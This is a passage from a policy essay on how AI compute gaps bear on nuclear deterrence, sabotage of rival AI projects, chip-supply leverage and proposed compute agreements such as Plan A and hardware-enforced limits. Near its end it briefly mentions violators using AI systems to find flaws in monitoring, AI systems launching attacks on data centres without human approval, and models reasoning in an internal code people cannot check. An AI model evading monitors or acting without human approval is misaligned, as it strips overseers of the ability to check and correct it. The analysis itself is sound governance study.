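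*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the attacker's choice as a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's whole arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the attack. Attacking pays only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose D is 100 and I is negligible. The prize then has to be worth 900 if π is 10%, 100 if π is 50%, about 11 if π is 90%, and about 1 if π is 99%. Compute therefore matters to deterrence only if it changes π. While π is close to zero, a state with a tenth of the world's chips is as safe from a first strike as a state with half. If AI pushed π close to 1, that safety would disappear.

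The formula probably makes attacks look too attractive, because it treats a 1% chance of losing a hundred cities as no worse than the certain loss of one. The paper also claims that a race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work) has no equivalent of the second strike, because the winner would dominate the loser completely. That is true only if AGI lets the winner disarm a nuclear rival or block its missiles, which is the point in dispute.

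Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe three ways to defeat a second strike: destroy all the weapons at once, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or intercept the missiles after launch.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for low-frequency sound, which the ocean distorts and noise from passing ships helps mask. Winter-Levy says nuclear submarines have such trouble detecting one another that they sometimes collide. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors and by steering underwater drones. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in the Texas National Security Review, adds that sensors in chokepoints, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could warn of passing submarines.

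*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large AI lead could make submarines much easier to find. Radar satellites can sometimes see the wake of a moving submarine, and laser satellites could detect even a stationary one down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarine. An attacker would also use the radar satellites to search for mobile missile launchers, which are easy to destroy once located.

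An attacker has to find every submarine at the same moment, and one that escapes may carry as many as 200 warheads. If the attacker has an independent 95% chance of tracking each submarine, it has a 60% chance of tracking all ten in a fleet of ten. To have a 99% chance of tracking all ten, it needs a 99.9% chance for each. Small fleets are more exposed. Britain normally relies on a single missile submarine at sea, which the same attacker would have a 95% chance of finding.

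AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, because spotting a truck in satellite images is a pattern-recognition problem. Winter-Levy notes that US agencies probably collect more data than their analysts can read, and that China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them. But the defender can put netting over roads, build decoys and drive faster. At sea, it can play recordings of submarines through loudspeakers. These measures need few chips, so a state with a small share of compute can use them. MacDonald argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023) that scholars have vastly underestimated how hard mobile missiles are to track, because they implicitly assume that the state that owns the missiles operates them badly.

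### Missile defence and the cost of each shot

Attackers have usually had the advantage over missile defences because interceptors cost more than missiles. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If AI did most of the engineering and cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender could afford to outbuild the attacker. A state with this defence could launch a first strike and then shoot down any surviving missiles fired in retaliation.

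The illustration depends on a hundredfold fall in cost, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. That would help a richer state, but it wouldn't make the interceptor cheaper than the missile.

Even a tenfold cut in costs looks hard to achieve on Pimpale's own figures. Research and administration make up between half and about 70% of spending at two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the cut would have to come from production, which Pimpale thinks is possible because white-collar work also makes up much of the price of components. For example, a satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000, while its parts may cost a few thousand.

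Even a good missile defence would let some warheads through. If one submarine escaped and launched 200 warheads, a defence that stopped 95% of them would miss ten.

### Launch orders and the fear of losing them

Lalwani and Winter-Levy think a cyber attack on command networks may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. As the legal and security publication Lawfare points out, nuclear weapons aren't networked, so hackers would have to attack the systems that transmit launch orders. Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack early-warning systems outright, but thinks AI could find flaws that would delay a response or make operators doubt what they saw. An attacker can't rehearse any of these attacks on the real target.

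States can also arrange to retaliate without a working chain of command. By most accounts, if the Soviet Perimeter system detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Automating the decision would preserve their deterrent but make an accidental war more likely. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, treated it as a malfunction.

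A state may take such risks even if its weapons are safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that the mere impression that a rival can find a state's missiles could undermine deterrence. The Texas National Security Review article argues that states confident in their second strike are less likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear forces.

Researchers disagree about whether defenders can keep up. *The Standstill Conundrum* predicts that new sensors and data analysis will leave states unable to guarantee retaliation. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) says that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, though it would risk an arms race. It also says that nuclear forces take a very long time to modify. If AI greatly sped up weapons research, defenders might find flaws in their forces too late to fix them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second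 Strike* concludes that a state with a large technological lead could carry out a disarming strike, but could not be certain enough of success to justify trying.

Large, varied nuclear arsenals therefore look secure against a rival whose AI is a year ahead, but less so against one with a much larger lead. Small arsenals would become vulnerable first. A small compute share makes a nuclear power only slightly less safe, as long as the gap in AI capability stays moderate.

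### Sabotage as a veto

A state that fears losing its deterrent could attack a rival's AI project before it succeeds, by methods ranging from corrupting a training run to bombing a data centre. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would attack any project that threatened their survival. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

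Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a rival's AI projects are easy to damage because frontier data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. If they are right, a state with very little compute can block the AI development of the state with the most.

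Iran has shown that a country doesn't need its own AI chips to threaten those of others. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention an Iranian drone strike on an Amazon data centre and Iranian threats against OpenAI's site in the UAE. One estimate they cite puts the cost of war insurance in the Gulf at $5 million for $100 million of cover, 19 times what it was before. But most American compute is in the United States, where a missile strike could start a nuclear war. A state that couldn't retaliate after a nuclear attack would probably have to use covert means to block the use of that compute.

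A state trying to deter a rival from building superintelligence would also have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a new algorithm, as American officials apparently missed the work behind DeepSeek-R1. A state could overlook a rival's progress and fail to stop it, or mistake a national cloud-computing programme for a threat and start an unnecessary war. Spying on a laboratory closely enough to judge its progress also makes it easier to steal its methods, so the laboratory has a strong reason to resist.

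Rivals' ability to intervene also depends on the kind of training. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that large initial training runs could be fairly easy to sabotage, while a small amount of further training on an existing model might give rivals no warning. AI Frontiers adds that development is spread over at least a dozen American laboratories, many with several sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated AI research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to notice. The 17-month acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculated is closer to that timescale than to a breakthrough in days.

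Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that attribution would be less reliable than in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by disabling a project in advance, so the saboteur can stay anonymous. That is a good answer if the aim is delay, but a weaker one for the rest of their plan, in which early, limited sabotage warns a rival that it has crossed a line. The warning works only if the rival knows who sent it, and a rival that guesses wrong may retaliate against the wrong country.

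Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses about what it would lose in an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow a determined state by making it spend money on protection. They also want states to avoid hardening their sites in ways that rivals would see as escalation, but a leading state that expected an attack would have a strong reason to harden its sites anyway.

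The veto's value depends on how long it delays the leader. If the follower is 12 months behind, a 12-month interruption lets it catch up, but a corrupted run that delays the leader by two weeks barely matters. With delays that short, the follower would have to attack repeatedly, against networks that the leader's better AI was helping to defend. Pimpale thinks interventions like this work only if they come early. The veto is therefore strongest while the gap is small and the follower needs it least.

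### Leverage over the supply of chips

Some countries with few AI chips control inputs that everyone else needs to make them. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that AI chips use. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that China's strong position in critical minerals is one of the supply chain's weak points for the democracies. A supplier's power has little to do with its compute share, because a missing part stops production however cheap it is.

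A threat to cut off chip supplies applies only to new chips, since those already in data centres keep working. At the current growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, a state that got no new chips for a year would end it with 30% of the compute it would otherwise have had. After a three-month interruption, it would have about 74%. A supplier can therefore seriously damage a rival's plans over a year, but can do little in a two-week crisis.

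Using this leverage against the United States would be difficult. Forethought suggests that middle powers could ultimately threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, and later demand kill switches on American data centres. It admits that the first idea is far outside mainstream politics. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, sees no way Washington would let another country dictate its AI policy. He thinks real coercion would require threatening to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure, and he praises one proposal for being open about this.

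The United States can also retaliate. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) say Europe depends on the US for security guarantees, energy and digital infrastructure, and conclude that its main levers give it limited influence. A monopoly on one component gives a country less leverage over a customer if it badly needs something from that customer. The Netherlands, for example, could stop shipping lithography machines, but it relies on American protection.

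A milder kind of leverage may be easier to use. Chatham House recommends that middle powers specialise in one segment of the supply chain until others can't do without them. This might secure continued access to American models without any explicit threat.

### What Europe's 5% is worth

Negele and colleagues estimate that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. The United States has about 75%, or 15 times as much. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a single European project that used the same fraction of Europe's chips as its American rivals use of America's would be 14 months behind them. Negele and colleagues put the actual lag of European AI companies at 6 to 12 months. As with China, copying and the division of American compute among rivals probably explain some of the difference.

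A single country with a fifth of Europe's chips would do worse, with a ratio of 75 to 1 and a lag of almost two years. Pooling compute also increases output when training and inference both benefit from scale. With c at 1, five countries that each have 1% of world compute and train separate models together produce a fifth as much as one project with all 5%.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a project for countries other than the United States and China. It argues that without one, these countries must either depend on foreign models or let their economies and armed forces fall behind. Foreign suppliers can raise prices, withhold the best versions or cut off access. Open models only partly solve this, because licences can forbid military use and governments may stop developers from publishing the most capable ones.

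The planned hardware is modest. The EU wants five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. If each chip did twice the work of an H100, 500,000 of them would equal 1 million H100e, less than the 1.5 million now in Colossus 2 alone. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported in June 2026 that construction hadn't begun. Abecassis and colleagues value the EU's commitments at over €20 billion, which would buy roughly one leading cluster at the $20.6 billion they project for 2028.

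The argument about talent is stronger, though overstated. Of the 100 most cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left years ago for American laboratories, and the project would have to persuade them to return.

A wider coalition of every country outside the United States and China would host about 18% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count, nearly twice China's share and a quarter of America's. A project that could use all of it would be about seven months behind the United States. But American companies own some of those chips and Chinese companies rent others, so the coalition could not take control of all of it. Its members would also have to agree on where to build and who could use the models. A small member could gain a lot of influence if the project would fall below a threshold without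 it, as in a vote with a quota.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a coalition that includes the United States and combines its members' energy, capital and supply chains. It would give Europe access to much more compute but leave in place the dependency that Abecassis and colleagues want to end.

WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that models near the frontier are good enough for most work in manufacturing, health care and shipping, and that countries such as Britain and Canada should concentrate on using them widely. This seems sensible for prosperity, but it offers less protection against an adversary using a better model to look for flaws in the same systems. Europe's protection from outright coercion comes mainly from British and French nuclear weapons and the American alliance, and its 5% of compute adds little to either.

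### The time it takes to turn software into force

A state can turn a lead in software into usable force only after it has built, powered and tested the equipment and trained people to use it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to operation in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. If the United States and Germany got the same model on the same day and each needed a new data centre to use it, Germany would start using it about 18 months after the United States.

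Slow construction doesn't automatically cancel a lead, because the rival may have to build too. What matters is how soon the rival can respond. Suppose the leader needs d months to field a weapon, the rival starts responding after s months, and the response takes r months. The leader then has

usable window = s + r − d

months in which it has the weapon and its rival has no answer. If the result is negative, the rival is ready first. The numbers below are only illustrations.

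| Case | d | s | r | Usable window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival builds the same weapon, starting 6 months later | 24 | 6 | 24 | 6 months |
| The rival sees the construction and builds decoys | 24 | 6 | 12 | None |
| The leader secretly improves how it analyses existing satellite data | 3 | 12 | 12 | 21 months |

Satellites, interceptors and underwater sensors belong in the second row, because rivals can see them. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of its radar constellation in 2028, and Pimpale expects costs to fall enough in the mid-2030s to make his larger systems practical. If Chinese models stay less than a year behind, China will have AI as good as today's American systems long before then. It will still have fewer chips, but Negele and colleagues count industrial scale and centralised decision-making among China's strengths, and both would help it build countermeasures.

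The third row is more dangerous. Winter-Levy points out that if a state suddenly got better at processing the intelligence it already collects, other states might not notice, so they wouldn't know to respond. A state can also use new cyber attacks without building new factories. A short lead is therefore more likely to matter in intelligence and hacking than in missile defence.

Armed forces may be slow to trust even software that works. According to the Texas National Security Review article, a key obstacle to the American military adopting AI is the difficulty of validating it in critical systems. Winter-Levy expects testing, changes in doctrine and rehearsal to take much longer than the technical breakthrough, even if AI progress is very fast. The delay would be greatest for a disarming nuclear strike, which might involve thousands of steps with no room for error. If a president were told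 that an AI had located every Chinese warhead, Lalwani doubts the president would believe it or be certain enough to attack.

A state may also decline to use an advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power for several years after 1945 but didn't attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public wouldn't tolerate it. A state that does use force may still not achieve its goals. Winter-Levy gives the examples of Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States had unquestioned technological superiority but lost after years of fighting.

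## Whether an agreed split would hold

Two states that would both lose from a fight can usually find a division that each prefers to fighting. Compute is awkward to divide because the division changes who would win a later fight. The political scientist James Fearon studied this problem in a 1996 paper, *Bargaining over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, using territory as a leading example. A state that gives up one province may also lose the hills it would need to defend the next province.

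Fearon found that such bargains don't have to end in war. If each slice of land improves the stronger side's odds of winning a war only slightly, it can demand one slice at a time, and the weaker side never loses enough at once to make fighting worthwhile. The weaker side may still end up with almost nothing. War becomes likely when a single slice, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds sharply, because nobody can enforce a promise by the stronger side not to exploit the pass.

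Each extra thousand chips may add a little to what a state can do, as more ordinary land would. But if an extra thousand would carry the state over a capability threshold, those chips are more like the pass.

### How a shift in power defeats a fair deal

Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several seemingly different causes of war. The declining side fights because the rising side can't compensate it in time.

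Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods. A war would permanently settle who gets it and reduce each side's payoff by 1. The weaker side has a 40% chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to it. If it waits, only nine periods of the prize remain and its chance of winning is lower. The stronger side can offer it the whole prize for the current period, which is worth 1. After that, the stronger side has no reason to concede more than the weaker side could then get by fighting.

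| Weaker side's chance next period | Value of fighting next period | Most that peace can give | Value of fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.35 | 1.35 | 3 |
| 33.3% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 37% | 2.33 | 3.33 | 3 |

If the weaker side's chance of winning a war is about to fall to 15%, it does better by fighting now, even though both sides would prefer a deal. A deal worth 3 to the weaker side would leave the stronger side with 7, compared with only 5 from war, so the stronger side would gladly sign. But the weaker side would receive most of its share after its chance had fallen, when the stronger side could refuse to hand it over.

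The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the weaker side's chance of winning fell over four periods from 40% to 35%, 29%, 22% and then 15%, the stronger side could offer enough to keep the peace at every step. If each side's losses from fighting were 3 or more, the weaker side would gain nothing by starting a war and would have to accept its decline. Losses in a war between nuclear powers would be far greater than that, so a state facing a sudden shift would probably try something less destructive, such as sabotage or leaving the agreement and racing while it still had a chance.

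The balance of power can shift a lot even if both sides keep their agreed shares of compute. In the ratio formula for contests, a side with 40% of the compute has a 40% chance of winning when the decisiveness exponent is 1. If automated research raised the exponent to a little over 4, that chance would fall to 15%. An equal split is safer because each side has a 50% chance whatever the exponent is, but only if each side's compute is counted correctly. If one side secretly had 52% and the exponent rose to 5, the other side's chance would be 40%.

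### Breaking out

Break-out means leaving or cheating on an agreement to gain an advantage before others can respond. A state could break out of a compute agreement by using hidden chips, or by taking chips the agreement allowed for serving customers and using them for research.

The most detailed recent work on hidden chips supports a proposed deal between the United States and China. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project call it Plan A in *AI 2040* (2026). Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. Under the plan, inspectors would trace existing chips by checking chipmakers' customer records and looking for buildings that draw as much power as a city. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that this would find 98.5% of them. Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, adds that a state secretly using the other 1.5% would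 need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

That figure is consistent with the group's estimate, reported in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A project using a hidden 1.5% of a country's chips has a 67th of the compute, so by this estimate an explosion that would take a year on the full stock would take the project about 19 years.

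If the full stock could do it in a month, however, the hidden chips could do it in 19 months. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo similarly argues that anyone who thinks a small secret cluster could reach superintelligence within two years should expect the large legal data centres to get there within months. Someone who is pessimistic about enforcement for this reason should therefore also be more alarmed about having no agreement.

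Kokotajlo prefers a slowdown to a complete halt partly because of hidden projects. A hidden project would eventually overtake legal ones if they all stopped. Legal projects that keep moving can stay ahead, though not by much, because a hidden project will probably copy their discoveries.

Chips held openly are a larger reserve. Suppose an agreement lets each state use 20% of its compute for research and training, and one state suddenly switches all its compute to that work. It then has five times as much research compute without building or hiding any chips, and by the group's rule its research goes about three times as fast. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year takes four months. Customers would notice within minutes that their AI services had stopped, so the state couldn't keep the switch secret, but it might not need to if its rivals took five months to respond.

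Arms-control negotiators often judge agreements by this kind of margin. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Under a compute agreement, detection and response together would likewise have to take less time than break-out. Past agreements also suggest that open withdrawal is a danger alongside secret cheating. Alexander notes that the Iran deal barely lasted two years, and that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The United States left the Iran deal openly and Russia openly suspended New START, much as Japan had announced that it was leaving the naval ratios.

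### Majorities that shut out the rest

An agreement among many holders can fail because a majority would gain by excluding the rest. Tom Davidson of Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output, where larger economies grow faster. Any 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. If this continued, the bloc would be down to two people after seven rounds.

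People who foresaw this might refuse to exclude anyone. Davidson gives four reasons why they might still exclude others: they could accept the risk, share an ideology that made later splits unlikely, use AI to make binding promises to one another, or live in a single country whose government could prevent a split. He finds the shared ideology and the single government most convincing. For example, democracies might form an alliance that excludes authoritarian states without expecting half of its members to be excluded next.

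Davidson's example uses shares of output, and a bare majority increases its share slowly. Under the hyperbolic equation, the bloc of 51 has only 52% of output after its first doubling. It has to grow nearly 200-fold to reach 90%, and by then the excluded 49 have grown about 23-fold. The 49 would have a long time to copy the bloc's technology or win over two of its members, enough to reverse the majority.

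Coalitions also become easier to form as shares become more equal. The United States now hosts 72% of the world's compute, so no coalition has a majority without it. Forethought gives Plan A's projected split for 2040 as 35% for the United States, 20% for China and 45% for everyone else. Any two of the three would then have a majority, if "everyone else" could act together. An agreement that brought China closer to parity would therefore give each of the three a new reason to worry that the other two might combine against it.

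### Limits on research

Limiting what holders do with their chips could keep power closer to their shares of compute. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo suggests that the US government could require AI companies to spend 80% of their compute on customers and 20% on research and training. He thinks they now use about half for research and training, and that the change might slow progress by 25% to 50%. The group's own rule gives a slowdown of 47% for a cut from half to a fifth. Kokotajlo stresses that he hasn't worked the idea out in detail, but expects it to be easy to enforce because inspectors would need to know only roughly what each data centre was doing.

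He also doubts that it would help China much. Chinese developers get many of their ideas from American developers, so slower American research would slow them too.

A percentage limit would leave the ratio between two states' research unchanged. If the United States has 72 units of compute and China has 10, a 20% limit allows them 14.4 and 2 units for research, which is still about 7 to 1. The limit would slow any shift in power, and Powell argues that slower shifts are easier to settle peacefully. But either side could then increase its research fivefold by breaking the agreement.

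The same absolute limit for everyone would do more to narrow the gap. Suppose the United States and China may each use only 2 units for research and training, and both know the same methods. Their models are then equally good, and the United States has 70 units left to run them on while China has 8, so American output is about nine times China's. With no limit, and with training and inference equally valuable, it would be 52 times China's. The equal ceilings in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty work on this principle. The state with more compute gives up most of its advantage in quality, so it would presumably want something in return.

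### Rules built into the chips

How well inspectors can check a limit on research depends on how often they visit and how well their instruments work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the hardware enforce the limit. The design, called flexHEG, puts a secure processor next to each AI chip to monitor what the chip is doing and block work that breaks the rules. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both and disables the chip if someone tries to open it. The design is flexible because the parties to an agreement can install new rules later, as long as all the required parties have signed them.

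In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie consider two kinds of agreement. In one, the chips produce evidence that each state is following the rules, and the states decide what to do about violations. In the other, the chips apply a common set of rules automatically. Automatic limits would make it much harder for a state to break out of the agreement by repurposing its chips for forbidden research, because it would first have to defeat the hardware in many thousands of them.

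Chip licences that expire add a further check. If each chip needs a new signature from the rival government every 30 days, the last chips stop working 30 days after the rival stops signing, which may be too late to prevent a fast break-out. Daily signatures would cut this to one day, but they would also let the rival shut down a large part of the economy overnight, and a failed communications link could do the same by accident.

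A mutual veto of this kind gives states equal power to stop each other's work, regardless of how much compute each has. A state with a tenth of the chips could halt the work of a state with seven-tenths as easily as the reverse. That would suit the smaller state, and it is one reason the larger might refuse.

A veto over changes to the rules is milder than a veto over the chips' operation, because the chips keep running when the parties disagree. But it favours whichever party prefers the existing rules. If a limit set in 2028 proved too loose by 2030, either state could block a stricter one.

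The enclosure has to withstand a government that has the chip in its own laboratory and can destroy thousands of others to learn how to open it. States would also have to locate or replace the millions of existing chips that lack the secure processor. So hardware rules would at first need inspections as well.

### Shared models and joint laboratories

When parties share models, each party's share of output comes closest to its share of compute, because they differ only in how many copies they can run. If one state trains the models and shares them afterwards, the others depend on it to keep its promise with each new model. A joint laboratory would avoid that problem by giving all members access from the start.

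Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an extreme version in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023). A single international institution would develop the most advanced AI, and governments would forbid anyone else to do so. This would end the race between laboratories, but disputes over power would become disputes over who controlled the institution.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines a possible precedent in Intelsat, a consortium founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members' votes were based on their investment, and the American member, Comsat, began with 61%. If members could not agree unanimously on a major question, a proposal needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share of the vote to pass. The United States could therefore block a proposal but needed support from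 some of the other members to pass one. American negotiators accepted less than full control, and the other members got a working satellite network years before they could have built their own.

Communications satellites were easier to share than advanced AI would be, because few governments thought a rival's use of them could threaten their survival. A joint AI laboratory would also teach the latest methods to engineers from every member state, who could later leave with that knowledge, while any chips would stay in the country that housed them. If China withdrew from a laboratory with data centres in Texas, it would keep its trained engineers but leave the chips to the United States.

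### Siting plants within a rival's reach

American officials faced the same question about atomic plants in 1946. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. It also proposed spreading the plants among countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would have an unmistakable warning and similar plants with which to respond.

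The plan failed. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version at the United Nations that added punishments no great power could veto. The United States intended to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Neither government would accept being the weaker party during the transition, the problem that Fearon and Powell later analysed.

Plan A uses the location of data centres more aggressively. After the agreement, the United States would build its new data centres within China's reach, in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own within US reach, in a country such as Canada. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if the deal collapsed, each side could seize the other's sites, but the operators would probably destroy the chips first to prevent their capture, leaving neither side with them. Destroying a data centre in Mongolia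 would also be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at one outside Washington.

The hosts would gain power out of proportion to their own compute. Mongolia has almost no AI industry, but under this arrangement it could threaten to shut down a large part of America's. Kokotajlo accepts that this would be a big concession and suggests offering it in exchange for cooperation. Canadians might not want to host data centres that would be targets. One critic quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) can't imagine Canadian voters agreeing to thousands of Chinese data centres, however good the terms. Kokotajlo replies that the two governments could choose another country.

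A third large holder of compute would make it harder to decide where to put data centres. Forethought points out that if Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within range of American attack and some within range of Chinese attack. The United States could then destroy only part of Europe's compute and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. If Europe and China cooperated, the United States could not stop them.

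### Plan A as a whole

The siting is part of an agreement that would begin around 2029 or 2030, when, in the plan's scenario, AI is on the verge of an intelligence explosion. The United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would then locate existing chips and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that both countries could inspect. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop. 80,000 Hours puts the initial hardware cost at less than $10 billion, and says the hardware would then add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

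Companies would keep developing AI up to a capability ceiling that the two governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s, they would stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and use very large numbers of AI systems at that level to work out how to make more powerful AI safe. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040 instead of 2030.

Under Plan A, all research in these data centres would be public. Anyone could read the logs of what each company was training and how, although customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly inspections, because after each inspection a company would know it had a month until the next one. With public logs, a company's competitors would have the skill and the motive to report anything dangerous. Nobody could keep better methods for itself, so a state's output would depend mostly on its compute. In this respect Plan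 A comes closer than the other proposals to making power proportional to compute.

Publication has a cost for enforcement, since a hidden project would get every new method free.

The plan would also allow each country to double its output at most once a year, because growth at different rates would upset any balance. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%. If they start equal, the American economy is nine times as large after ten years. According to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments would enforce the limit by auctioning permits for new computing and robot capacity, and would pay the proceeds to their citizens. The auctions would only divide capacity among companies within a country, so the balance between countries would depend on the national limits.

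The last part is what the group calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each state would site its new data centres within the other's reach and build chips that stop working unless the rival keeps sending a code. Neither measure would apply to chips that existed before the agreement. If the deal broke down, destroying the new compute would therefore return both states to roughly the balance they started with.

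China would have more reason than the United States to fear a collapse of the deal. Forethought puts the split before the deal at 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for the rest of the world. Under the deal, China would go from a tenth of America's compute to more than half by 2040. If each side then destroyed the other's new data centres, China would fall back to a tenth. The United States would lose more chips but regain its ten-to-one lead.

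Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend the plan but give a 5% to 20% chance that anything like it will happen. Kokotajlo also cites a roughly 15% chance that it would end in catastrophe even if governments adopted it.

### Stored compute and banned methods

In its article on "dry tinder", Forethought argues that a breakdown of Plan A would be more dangerous than having no agreement, because chips would keep accumulating while governments held back software. Forethought calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 as at the start, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own rule, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

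Banned methods would accumulate as well. Researchers would publish their discoveries, and governments would decide which were too dangerous to use. A state that broke the agreement could start using all the banned methods at once. If the ban held back a 1.5-fold improvement each year, the combined improvement after five years would be 7.6-fold, on top of the gain from extra chips. By then many more countries and companies would have enough compute to try this.

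The two-week and one-day figures probably overstate the danger, because they leave out experiments that take a fixed time however many chips are available. If these experiments made up half of the original year, an explosion would take six months in 2033. If they made up 5%, it would take about a month in 2033 and 19 days in 2040. Even a month would give a rival very little time to detect the violation, agree on what it meant and act.

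Forethought has three doubts about whether destruction would work as a safeguard. Detection might take days, especially if the violator used millions of AI systems to look for flaws in the monitoring. Destruction might also take days, if the violator had disabled the kill switches or sent troops to defend its data centres. The violator could use that time to copy its models and methods elsewhere, so it would begin the next race ahead.

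Forethought's main doubt is whether the victim of a violation would retaliate. Fear of retaliation deters a nuclear state from attacking. Under Plan A, the victim would have the same fear, which would protect the violator. If the United States broke the deal, China could either destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or hold back and keep racing. Suppose AI-run industry made up 80% of what China had to lose, and China would lose everything if the United States came to dominate it. Even if retaliation were certain to prevent domination, it would be worthwhile only if China thought the chance of being dominated otherwise was above 80%. This threshold would rise as economies came to depend more on AI.

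The other side would also have to destroy a violator's chip factories and robots as well as its data centres, because otherwise the violator could soon rebuild. Forethought thinks governments are unlikely to do this to most of their physical economy. It suggests letting highly reliable AI systems attack data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm would be disastrous, and no officer could decide that the warning was a mistake, as Stanislav Petrov did.

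Kokotajlo agrees that destruction would be enormously expensive and says this is deliberate, because he wants states to use it only to stop something worse, not in a quarrel over tariffs. He also concedes that it might fail. If American companies could plausibly argue that their superintelligence would be safe, other governments might not dare to wreck the world economy over a risk they thought was small. Even then, he argues, the world would have had several years of slower progress and public argument about safety.

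This answer is reasonable if rivals are right that the danger is small, but less reassuring if they have misjudged it. Kokotajlo says mistakes by regulators are his greatest concern.

Forethought would rather start by banning new chip factories and data centres and letting software improve slowly. If that agreement failed, states would need years to build the missing compute. They could also allow more chips later if that turned out to be safer. Building the chips first and cutting back later would mean persuading governments to demolish data centres that were already making money.

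Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but still leans towards Plan A. Governments can destroy chips but can't make people forget a better algorithm. More compute would also let developers use safer but less efficient methods. For example, current models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can check. A model that reasoned in its own internal code might do the same work with a tenth of the compute, and developers short of chips would find it hard to resist using one.

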